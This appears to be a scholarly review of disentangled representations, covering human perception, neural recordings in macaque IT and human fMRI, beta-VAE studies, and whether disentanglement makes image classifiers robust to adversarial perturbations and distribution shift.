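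Learning is a plausible source of separable dimensions. Sanborn and colleagues found that natural categories tend to vary along the dimensions that people treat as separable, such as shape and colour. They then built a model that started with no separable dimensions. After learning from experience how categories usually vary, it showed the same preferences for single dimensions as people do. However, this result does not show that people acquire separable dimensions in the same way.

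### The dispute over viewpoint

The best-known argument that people recognise objects independently of viewpoint is Irving Biederman's part-based theory of 1987. As *The many facets of shape* explains, Biederman proposed that people describe an object as an arrangement of simple solids, such as bricks and cylinders. He listed 36 of these solids, which he called geons. A cylinder with a curved handle is a mug if the handle is on the side and a bucket if it is over the top. Each geon has features that look much the same from most directions, such as a brick's straight parallel edges, which only an unusual viewpoint would hide. Since neither the parts nor their arrangement changes when an object turns, turning it should not make it harder to recognise as long as the parts remain visible.

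On the rival, view-based account, people store what an object looked like from particular directions and match new images to these memories. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* describes a later version in which people store features of views instead of whole views. Features that several objects share then help people recognise a new object from an angle they have never seen. This version still predicts imperfect recognition after a change of view, which agrees with many experiments on faces and unfamiliar objects.

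Recent experiments with everyday objects also found that rotation impaired recognition. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* reports two experiments in which people decided whether an object matched the item they had just seen. The researchers tipped the objects forwards or backwards by different amounts. Performance followed a curve that was roughly symmetrical around a rotation of 120 degrees. Response times varied reliably with viewpoint in both experiments, even though the second removed colour from the images.

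The researchers found the dependence on viewpoint only when the object matched the earlier item. They suggest that people can reject a mismatch using coarse features that don't change with rotation, since it takes less detail to see that something isn't a car than to identify it as a chair. The response times do not clearly support this idea, because the effect of viewpoint on them did not differ reliably between matches and mismatches.

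Such effects of viewpoint are evidence against the strongest claim of invariance, but they do not show that people store views. *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing* warns against inferring how people represent objects just from whether their performance depends on viewpoint. The vision scientist David Marr's theory shows why. According to *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, Marr thought that people first work out edges and surfaces as seen from where they stand, and only then build a three-dimensional description centred on the object. That description is the same for every viewpoint, but it could still be slower or harder to build from some viewpoints.

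People almost never recognise objects with perfect invariance, according to *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition*, and neither side needs to claim that they do. The paper also cites studies in which monkeys and pigeons recognising unfamiliar, similar-looking objects depended on viewpoint at first, but less so with training. In children, the ability to recognise an object from a simplified version of its shape also appears to depend on learning categories, according to *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*. Biederman's sparse descriptions of shape may therefore be partly a result of learning to recognise objects.

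Human face recognition is not invariant to rotation. People find faces much harder to recognise upside down, and the effect is usually larger than for other kinds of object. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change the features of the face or the distances between them, so a code that was fully invariant to rotation would have no difficulty with it. A likely reason for the difficulty is that people have seen far more upright faces than inverted ones.

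People also retain some information about viewpoint. *A simple optical flow model explains why certain object viewpoints are special* reports experiments in which people compared views of an object only 5 degrees apart. They distinguished the views better when one was direct, such as the front or side, than when both were oblique. People can therefore often recognise an object from a new angle and also judge the angle. But this does not show that they represent identity and viewpoint in separate parts of a code.

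### Dimensions from odd-one-out judgements

The experiments so far tested dimensions that researchers had chosen in advance. Another approach is to collect many judgements about everyday objects and look for dimensions that explain them. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) built on a 2020 analysis of this kind by Martin Hebart and colleagues. It used 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each one, a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out.

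The method gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds the results. Given three objects, it pairs the two most similar and predicts that people will choose the third as the odd one out. A computer adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible. Mahner and colleagues started with 150 dimensions and removed those that mattered for too few objects, which left 68. These captured 91.2% of the variation in similarity that any model could explain, given the noise in people's answers.

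Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "food" or "animal", partly because of two constraints. Mahner and colleagues favoured solutions in which most scores are zero, and they allowed no negative scores. They argue that this is realistic, because an object usually has only a few notable properties and one property should not cancel out another. The constraints also determine which axes the method finds. Suppose a dog scores (1, 0) on the dimensions "animal" and "red", and a brick scores (0, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees could change these scores to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarities stay the same, so the new axes predict people's choices equally well, but each now mixes "animal" with "red". The constraints rule out the new axes because the new scores include a negative number and no zeros.

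To compare people with a network, Mahner and colleagues applied the same method to VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used its internal activations for 24,102 photographs of the same objects to compute the odd one out in 20 million sets of three. The method produced 70 dimensions from these choices. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged whether each was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, about what kind of thing the object is. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same difference, though it was smaller for the image-and-text network CLIP.

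The similarities between objects in the human results had a correlation of 0.55 with those in the network results, and the best-matching pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. Dimensions that seemed to match could still differ in detail. The network's "animal" dimension gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Yet standard techniques for interpreting networks had seemed to confirm the labels that people gave to the network's dimensions. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so their agreement was a poor guide to whether they relied on the same properties.

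Finding nameable dimensions in human judgements does not show that human perception is disentangled, because the same method found many such dimensions in VGG-16, which was not trained to have a disentangled code. The task also lets people use what they know about objects, such as whether an object is edible, as well as what they see. And because people judged only one picture of each object, their answers cannot show whether an object keeps its position on a dimension when it is rotated or the lighting changes.

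People therefore have disentangled, invariant percepts only for some dimensions and over limited ranges of change. A network that has a separate entry for every factor, or that recognises objects equally well from every angle, goes beyond human perception. The evidence on learning also raises the possibility that people come to separate dimensions because they learn to recognise many kinds of object. Separate dimensions could then be a result of good recognition rather than its cause, so building them into a network might not make it recognise objects more reliably.

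## Does the visual brain separate the factors behind an image?

People's judgements give only indirect evidence about how the brain represents what they see. Someone may struggle to ignore the saturation of a colour patch because the visual system mixes it with brightness, or because the mixing happens later, when they decide which key to press. Recordings from neurons can test this more directly. Most of these recordings come from macaque monkeys, which, like people, rely heavily on vision and recognise objects easily.

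The claim that the brain separates factors such as identity, position and pose has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which has much broader support, is that each factor changes the joint activity of many neurons in its own direction. In the strong version, individual neurons each respond to a single factor.

### Untangling

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) described object recognition as a geometric problem. About a million nerve cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. If the firing rate of each cell is one coordinate, a single glimpse of a scene is a point in a space with a million dimensions. When a face turns, moves or comes closer, the point travels over a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. The surface has few dimensions because the view of a face can change in only a few ways.

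The manifolds of two faces normally don't touch, but they are so tangled that no flat boundary can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The signals from the retina therefore contain the information needed to tell the faces apart, but in a form that is hard to use.

Flat boundaries matter because a single neuron can implement one. It weights its inputs, adds them up, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Untangling means changing the code, step by step, until such a neuron can pick out an object whatever its pose.

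A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose there are two cells, each either silent (0) or active (1). Object A produces the pattern (0, 0) in one pose and (1, 1) in another, while object B produces (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both objects have the same average pattern, (½, ½), so any weighted sum has the same average for A as for B. No threshold can then put both poses of A on one side and both poses of B on the other. Now add a third cell that is active only when the first two both are:

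| | First pose | Second pose | First + second − 2 × third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 in both poses |
| Object B | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 in both poses |

A threshold of ½ now separates the objects. The third cell added no information, since its activity is determined by the other two, but it made the existing information easier to read out.

DiCarlo and Cox suggest that the brain does something similar on a large scale, since V1 has about 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells. They also suggest that the brain could use timing to learn which images belong together, because images seen in quick succession often show the same object.

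The main evidence for untangling was an experiment on about 200 neurons in IT, the last stage of the ventral stream. Linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum and a threshold, could identify an object's category from the neurons' firing rates within 300 milliseconds, despite changes in the object's position and size. More complex classifiers did little better. Linear classifiers failed on a V1 population of the same size, but that population was simulated. The neurons behind the paper's pictures of flattened face manifolds were also simulated.

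Other work has supported the general idea. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that, in rats, objects shown in 23 views each were more linearly separable in a higher visual area than in V1. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) compared weighted sums of IT firing rates with people's performance on 64 recognition tests. The sums predicted performance accurately, so this kind of read-out is a plausible link between IT and behaviour.

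### Does IT discard position and pose?

One way to untangle two objects is to collapse each object's manifold to a point, so that every view of a face produces the same activity, which is the textbook idea of invariance. The alternative is to flatten the manifolds and line them up, so that turning any person's head shifts the activity in the same direction.

In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues link these codes to two kinds of neuron. An "exemplar" neuron fires most for one preferred object, and fires less the more an object differs from it. An "axis" neuron increases its firing steadily as one property, such as head shape, changes, and does not respond to changes in other properties.

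Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (“Invariance”) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, found that neural codes become more tolerant of changes in position, size and context from V4 to IT. This doesn't show whether IT discards these factors. DiCarlo and Cox had already argued that IT keeps them, because its neurons respond only to objects in part of the visual field. This limit allows the population to carry information about where an object is, although the textbook view treats it as a flaw.

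DiCarlo and other neuroscientists later tested this directly. They made 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, such as cars, chairs and faces. Each image showed an object at a random position, size and pose on an unrelated photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. The team then recorded from neurons in V4 and IT in macaques and trained simple read-outs to estimate each property from the neurons' activity. IT gave better estimates than V4 for every property measured, including position, which researchers often regard as a low-level feature.

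The improvement must be in the format of the information, because later areas cannot add information about an image that the eye did not supply. The team also tested an artificial network trained only to categorise objects. Its highest hidden layer gave the best estimates of category, and also of position, size and pose, which it had not been trained to estimate.

So a network designed to discard position and pose would not be copying IT. But we can read out a factor even from a code that doesn't keep it separate, as with position in the entangled toy code (p + h, h). Testing for separation requires a model of what a disentangled code would look like, or a measure of how much the factors overlap.

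### The β-VAE

The best-known model of this kind is the β-VAE, short for beta-variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has two networks: an encoder that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from z. In the variational version, the encoder gives each entry, or latent unit, a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a fixed value. The model draws z at random from these distributions and passes it to the decoder. Training maximises

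E[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for the image, and p(z) is a fixed prior under which the units are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from this prior. For a single unit, it is

½ ( μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1 )

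A unit that has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty. A unit that encodes a value precisely, say with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds a penalty of about 3.8, which is multiplied by β. If β = 1, that unit is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.8. If β = 10, the improvement has to be more than 38. Raising β therefore makes the model use fewer units, and only for properties that matter a lot to the reconstruction. This usually makes the code more disentangled and the reconstructions less accurate. Setting β = 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE).

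The noise, which the encoder sets separately for each unit, probably explains why the units would line up with properties such as age or face width. The prior alone does not explain this, because a distribution of independent normal variables with equal variances looks the same after any rotation and so has no preferred axes. If face width matters more to the reconstruction than a smile does, the encoder does best by representing width precisely and the smile loosely, which it can do only if they have separate units. This process does not require labels for the properties.

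### Matching single units to single neurons

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used the β-VAE to test the strong claim about single neurons. The researchers reanalysed recordings from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective area within IT, in two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The monkeys saw each face three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. The researchers trained their models on mirror images of the same faces.

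To compare a model with the neurons, the researchers predicted each neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the model's units, using a regression method that favours few non-zero weights. Each neuron gets an alignment score, with a maximum of 1, which is high if one unit has nearly all the weight and low if the weight is spread evenly. Having one unit predict many neurons does not lower the model's score.

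Higgins and colleagues trained 400 β-VAEs, using 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20 and ten random starting points for each. They rated how disentangled each model was with a method that needs no labels for the factors. Across the models, this rating had a correlation of 0.96 with how well the model matched the neurons. The relationship also held among models with the same β, so it was not due only to differences in regularisation strength.

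They then compared the 51 most disentangled models with several alternatives:

| Comparison model | Where its units come from |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder and ordinary VAE | the same network design and faces, with a different training objective |
| PCA and ICA | standard linear methods for finding components of the pixel values |
| Classifier | the β-VAE's encoder, trained to tell the 2,100 faces apart |
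| VGG-Face | a larger network trained on 982,803 photographs of 2,622 people |
| Active appearance model | components of 80 facial landmarks, and of the faces after warping them to an average shape |

The β-VAEs matched the neurons significantly better than every alternative. Random codes with equally few active units also scored significantly lower, so the β-VAEs' advantage did not come just from having few units to share the weight. To set a ceiling, Higgins and colleagues replaced the model units with small groups of the real neurons and matched these to the whole population. The groups scored below 1 because several neurons often responded to similar properties. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from this ceiling.

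The most important control replaced the recorded neurons with artificial ones, each a random weighted average of the real neurons. Such averaging can preserve the information in the population, yet the β-VAEs' scores fell almost to those of the random codes. If the factors had been separate only at the level of the population, mixing the neurons should have made little difference. The result is therefore evidence that some neurons in AM correspond to individual factors.

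Higgins and colleagues also reconstructed 62 faces that the models had not seen in training. They estimated each latent unit from one matching neuron and passed the estimates to the decoder. The β-VAE needed 12 neurons, compared with 27 for the ordinary VAE and 30 for the autoencoder. When 300 people ranked the reconstructions, the rankings of the β-VAE's and the VAE's did not differ significantly, but the autoencoder's ranked differently from both.

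### How far the match goes

A unit can align well with a neuron without explaining most of its response. The 50-unit active appearance model predicted the neurons' responses best overall. A single β-VAE unit explained more than half as much variance as those 50 units together for only about 10% of the neurons. The β-VAEs also contained less information about the faces than most of the other models. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to the small set of training images and report that a larger, more suitable set at least doubled the number of disentangled dimensions.

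The meaning of the units is also less clear than phrases such as "a neuron for age" suggest. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people how a face changed when one unit of the model was varied, and asked them to choose from 17 labels, including "none of the above". Averaged over 11 units, 32.1% of people agreed on the most popular label, compared with 11.82% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% and exceeded 30% for six units. Some of the disagreement was between related labels, such as eye size and eye distance. But people labelled the model's units, not the neurons, so any meaning given to a neuron also depends on how well it matches a unit, and that match is imperfect too.

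The choice of photographs is a more serious limitation for the question of robust recognition. Every photograph showed a centred face from the front, under normal lighting and with no strong expression. The experiment could show that neurons separate properties such as hairstyle and face shape from each other, but not that they separate a person's identity from viewpoint, position or lighting, which are the changes a recognition system has to handle.

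### Disentangled models and human brain scans

*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to test a similar idea in people. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Four people had each viewed about 8,000 faces once and each of 20 test faces 40 to 60 times.

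The model was FactorVAE, a relative of the β-VAE that also pushes the units towards statistical independence. Soulos and Isik trained it on photographs of celebrities, which vary in lighting and viewpoint, and chose a version with 24 dimensions because it was the most disentangled. They themselves inspected the dimensions and agreed on labels for 16, such as "smile", "skin tone" and "3D rotation". They classed the other eight as entangled.

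They then used a weighted sum of the 24 dimensions to predict each voxel's response to the test faces. The predictions were better than chance in two face-selective regions, the occipital face area and the fusiform face area, but not consistently in a third, the posterior superior temporal sulcus. Lighting and image tone were the best predictors in the occipital face area. In the fusiform face area, which lies further forward, smile and skin tone also helped, though so did the background and one of the entangled dimensions.

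Soulos and Isik also tried to work out which of the 20 test faces a person was looking at. Eight dimensions relevant to identity, such as face width and hairline, did almost as well as all 24. The entangled dimensions did better than chance but added little to those eight.

The disentangled model predicted brain activity about as well as an ordinary VAE, so the results don't show that the human brain uses a disentangled code. The two models' codes also had a correlation of 0.92 after the best linear matching. A weighted sum can undo linear mixing, so this kind of prediction hardly depends on whether a model has one factor per unit or several mixed together. Disentanglement helps here by making the model easier to interpret. Researchers can ask where in the brain "smile" predicts activity, which they cannot do with a unit that has no clear meaning.

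### Neurons that mix factors

In many parts of the brain, single neurons respond to several things at once. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, whose activity depends on a mixture of aspects of a task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

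The mixing can be linear or non-linear. A neuron with activity p + h mixes position and hue linearly, because a change in position has the same effect whatever the hue. The third cell in the toy example of untangling mixes its inputs non-linearly, because switching on the first cell activates it only if the second is already active. This non-linear mixing made it possible to separate objects A and B with a weighted sum, which no linear mixture of the first two cells could have done. Non-linear mixing therefore helps a brain that has to learn many different tasks. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, recordings have found only marginal linear mixing.

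These findings show that a brain does not always need a separate neuron for each factor, and that mixing can be useful. They don't contradict the findings from AM, because the prefrontal cortex lies outside the ventral stream. The amount of mixing also differs between areas. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found more non-linearly mixed neurons in the prefrontal area than in the parietal area of macaques performing a memory task.

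Whether a neuron appears to respond to one property or to a mixture also depends on which properties researchers use to describe the image. Earlier work had found that explaining the response of a neuron in AM took six dimensions of the active appearance model on average. Higgins and colleagues could match many of the same neurons each to a single dimension found by the β-VAE.

### How a population can separate what its neurons mix

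A population can keep factors separate even if every neuron mixes them. Take two neurons with activities p + h and p − h, where p (position) and h (hue) are now ordinary numbers. Both neurons respond to position and to hue, but their sum, 2p, depends only on position, and their difference, 2h, depends only on hue. Changing p moves the pair of activities in the direction (1, 1), and changing h moves it in the direction (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so each factor has its own line in the space of activities, although neither line coincides with a neuron's axis. This code counts as disentangled under the group-based definition, which requires separate subspaces but not separate units.

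Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call a code of this kind factorised and measure how far a population achieves it. They find the subspace in which the other factors produce most of their variance, then compute

factorisation = 1 − (variance from the factor inside that subspace) / (total variance from the factor)

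The toy codes show what the measure captures:

| Code | Effect of raising p by 1 | Effect of raising h by 1 | Factorisation of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, h) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (p + h, p − h) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| (p + h, h) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | ½ |

In the last code, half the variance from hue lies along the same direction as the variance from position. Invariance, unlike factorisation, depends on how much a factor changes the neurons' activity. A factor can change that activity a lot and still be perfectly factorised.

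Lindsey and Issa applied the measure to existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, made while macaques viewed 64 objects in varying poses and on varying backgrounds. Object identity was more separate from the other factors than in a control with shuffled identity labels. Both separation and invariance increased from V4 to IT.

To test whether factorisation matters, they altered the recorded data. They rotated the average responses to the 64 objects so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This preserved invariance and the amount of variation within and between objects, but made the two kinds of variation overlap. A classifier then became much worse at identifying the objects from responses in both V4 and IT. Invariance alone therefore cannot explain how well a simple read-out identifies objects from these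 neurons. Because the test altered recorded data rather than activity in a monkey's brain, it shows that factorisation is useful for a read-out, but not that the monkey relies on it.

Lindsey and Issa also tested a range of artificial networks on 4,000 images, varying pose, camera viewpoint, background and lighting one at a time. Networks that factorised these properties more strongly tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and people. Greater invariance to background and lighting also went with better predictions, but greater invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. This fits the earlier finding that IT keeps information about pose. Lindsey and Issa describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

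Their measure gives the same result whether each neuron represents one factor or a mix of several, and they say either is possible. It therefore supports only the weak claim, but for more kinds of objects than faces. The main evidence for the strong claim is Higgins and colleagues' study of one small area, where researchers had selected neurons that responded to faces.

### Does a separated code resist attack?

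None of these studies measured whether a separated code makes recognition harder to attack, and the geometry alone doesn't guarantee that it does. A linear read-out assigns every pattern of activity on one side of its boundary to the same category, including patterns far from any it was trained on. DiCarlo and Cox thought this was not a serious problem for the brain, because neurons have minimum and maximum firing rates and their responses overlap, so no image can produce most of these strange patterns.

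That reply depends on what the earlier stages of a system can do. Salvatore and colleagues found noise images that an ordinary artificial network confidently classified as cats, so strange images can reach the wrong side of a boundary in such networks. Recordings made with ordinary photographs of faces and objects cannot show whether the same is true of IT, because that depends on how the brain responds to unusual images.

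Factorisation could still help a little. In the code (p + h, h), a read-out recovers p by subtracting the second entry from the first, so a disturbance of size d in the code can change the estimate of p by up to about 1.4d. In the code (p, h), the same disturbance can change the estimate by at most d. Lindsey and Issa found a related effect in a simulation with random noise, where classifiers trained on only a few examples did worse when two factors shared a direction. But these calculations start from a disturbance in the code, while an attacker changes pixels. A network's earlier layers may turn a tiny pixel change into a large change in the code.

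The networks that Lindsey and Issa tested also suggest that moderate factorisation is not enough to make a network robust. The trained networks separated all four factors more than an untrained network did, yet they included standard ImageNet classifiers, which small perturbations easily fool. Stronger disentanglement might help, but finding out requires building it into networks and attacking them.

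## Do disentangled representations make networks more robust?

The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists robustness among the benefits of disentanglement. Testing that claim requires networks with disentangled representations, but networks do not reliably learn these from unlabelled images.

### Can a network learn a disentangled code?

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled images alone are never enough to learn disentangled representations. A method also needs inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others.

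An example with two factors shows why. Suppose pictures of a disc vary in size s and brightness b. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to define two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2

v = (s − b)/√2

These are also normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent too. Raising u makes the disc bigger and brighter, and raising v makes it bigger and dimmer. Generating pictures from u and v produces the same pictures, equally often, as generating them from s and b, so no number of unlabelled pictures can provide evidence for one description over the other. Yet a code with one entry for s and one for b is disentangled if the factors are s and b, but entangled if they are u and v.

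The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent factors whose distributions have a density. Each such set can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same joint distribution but each depend on every old factor. The old factors don't have to be normal, because one can transform each to be normal, rotate the axes, and then reverse the first transformation.

People would choose size and brightness because they know that one can change without the other. A learner cannot get this knowledge from single pictures, but it can from pairs. If two pictures differ only in the size of the disc, they differ in both u and v, so a learner that knows that only one factor has changed can reject u and v. The β-VAE has a different bias, since each unit has its own noise, but this would not separate s from b if both mattered equally to the reconstruction.

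Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, at six regularisation strengths on seven sets of simple images, such as flat shapes and model cars. They used 50 random seeds for each combination, which made 12,600 models in total. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different representations.

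Without labels, it was also hard to tell the good runs from the bad ones. When the researchers took the settings that had scored best on one dataset and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that even with labels, different scores can give different answers about which codes are disentangled.

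Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes make it easier to learn from few examples. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from each code, and divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a higher ratio. But the models had mostly failed to disentangle the factors, so better models might give a different result. The same group recommended using a small amount of supervision instead of none in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

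### When the encoder has seen the change before

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. The images varied in seven factors: the angles of the finger's three joints, and the cube's colour, rotation and position along two axes. Some factors were correlated, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and others on pairs that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled representations. On one common measure of disentanglement, 29% of the models trained on pairs scored above 99%.

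They then trained small predictors to estimate the factors from each code, and tested them on images unlike those in the predictors' training data. In only some of the tests, the images were also unlike those in the encoder's training data.

| Test images | New to the predictor? | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cubes in other colours from the encoder's training set | yes | no | strong for decision trees, mild for neural networks |
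| Simulated cubes in colours outside that set | yes | yes | weaker, but still present for decision trees |
| Photographs of a real robot | yes | yes | minor at best |

The toy codes for a cup with position p and hue h suggest why disentanglement helped in the first test. Suppose a predictor learns to estimate position only from pictures of red cups, which have h = 0. With the entangled code (p + h, h), it can learn that the first entry is the position, which is correct for every red cup. For a cup with h = 0.3, its estimate will be wrong by 0.3. With the disentangled code (p, h), the same rule is correct for any hue. Decision trees benefit most because they examine one entry at a time, whereas a neural network can learn to combine entries.

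This advantage depends on the encoder putting the right values in the code. If a new colour causes the encoder to put the wrong value in the entry for the cube's position, keeping colour in a separate entry will not correct the error.

Adding random noise to the training images had the opposite effect. It made no difference when the inputs were new only to the predictor, but helped significantly when they were new to the encoder too. With noise, the average error in the cube's position was below 5% of its range on each axis, even in the real photographs. This experiment tested robustness to a change of image source. Noise is much less useful against an attacker, as the earlier MNIST experiment showed.

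An adversarial perturbation is more like the tests in which the encoder sees something new. It changes the pixels in a way not seen in ordinary training images, and the damage occurs while the encoder computes the code. Dittadi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but their results give little reason to expect disentanglement to help against them.

### New combinations of familiar factors

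If a network represents shape and colour separately, it should in principle handle a blue cube after seeing only red cubes and blue balls. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. It is a kind of robustness to distribution shift that disentanglement seems particularly well suited to provide.

Montero and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 and 2022, and Xu and colleagues tested it separately. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), both groups found that more disentangled variational autoencoders were no better at handling combinations missing from the training images, and sometimes worse. Montero and colleagues picked the missing combinations by hand, while Xu and colleagues split the combinations randomly between training and testing.

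*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar failure in classification. The researchers trained several hundred variational autoencoders on three datasets of simple objects, leaving out certain combinations of shape and size. They then trained more than 1,000 classifiers on the resulting codes and tested them on the missing combinations. Accuracy was generally low and often no better than guessing. Linear classifiers did even worse and almost never beat guessing. A flexible classifier might have failed by learning a false association between shape and size, but that explains the linear classifiers' failure less well, because simpler classifiers should be less prone to it.

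A likely reason is that factors interact in the image. Rotation by 90 degrees changes the outline of a heart but not that of a square, so a network cannot predict how a rotated heart looks by adding what it has learned about hearts to what it has learned about rotated squares. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites later work by Montero and colleagues (2024) in which models with highly disentangled codes still failed on new combinations when the factors interacted.

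Some disentangled models do generalise well. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives the coordinates of each pixel. The researchers trained it on pictures of circles that never appeared in the middle of the image. When they tested it on circles in the middle, its code continued almost perfectly through the gap, while a model with a standard decoder had a highly entangled code. But the coordinates gave the decoder built-in information about how position works in images, which could explain both the disentangled code and the good generalisation without one causing the other.

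The question is still open. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositionality as debated, and notes that Montero and colleagues studied only unsupervised models and models that represent each object separately. The negative results do show that having a separate entry for each factor does not guarantee that a network will cope with new combinations of factors.

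### Attacking a disentangled classifier

A classifier doesn't need to separate every factor. It could divide its representation into two parts, one for what matters to the label and one for everything else, and use only the first to classify. An attacker who changed only the second part would not affect the answer.

Dang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Transmitted Information Bottleneck*, built a classifier of this kind, which they call DisTIB. It turns an image X with label Y into two codes: A for the information about the label, and Z for the rest, such as handwriting style. Leaving out a constant, training minimises

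−[ I(X; A, Z) + I(A; Y) ] + β [ I(X; A) + I(X; Z) ]

Here I(·;·) is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another. The first bracket rewards the codes for together describing the whole image, and A for predicting the label. The second bracket penalises each code for carrying information about the image, which discourages the two from storing the same information. Information-bottleneck methods compress a code while keeping its information about the label.

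Dang and colleagues compared DisTIB with seven other such methods. One was VIB, a standard version that compresses the code but doesn't divide it. These are the accuracies on test images, with ε as the limit on the change to each pixel:

| Data | Method | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VIB | 97.6% | 73.4% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| MNIST | DisTIB | 98.8% | 94.8% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
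| CIFAR-10 | VIB | 97.9% | 62.4% | 19.8% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DisTIB | 98.1% | 73.2% | 51.3% | 31.9% |

The differences are large, but the attack was weak. It took a single gradient step, and Croce and Hein found that even PGD can make a defence look far more robust than it is. DisTIB also draws its codes at random from distributions that the encoder computes, so a single gradient may point in a poor direction. A strong test would use an adaptive attack, designed specifically for DisTIB, that should at least average the gradient over many random draws and take many steps.

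The CIFAR-10 figures are also suspiciously high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is more than three times the RobustBench limit of 8/255. At that smaller limit, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, only slightly above DisTIB's 73.2%. DisTIB's encoders are three-layer fully connected networks, which would not normally reach 98.1% on CIFAR-10 from raw pixels. Their inputs may have been features from another network, in which case the attack may not have changed pixels. DisTIB was also not compared with any adversarially trained network.

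Dang and colleagues proved that, at the optimum of their training objective, A contains all the information about the label and nothing else about the image. This does not imply robustness, because the proof concerns information averaged over the data distribution, and adversarial examples lie outside that distribution. If an ordinary classifier were right about every natural image, its predicted label would also meet the condition they proved for A, even if an attacker could easily change that prediction.

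In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis cite two works, from 2021 and 2024, as evidence that disentangled representations improve robustness. Their own theory also suggests how separating features could protect a network.

### When features share directions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and activating one feature partly activates others. This interference usually does little harm because only a few features are active in any one image.

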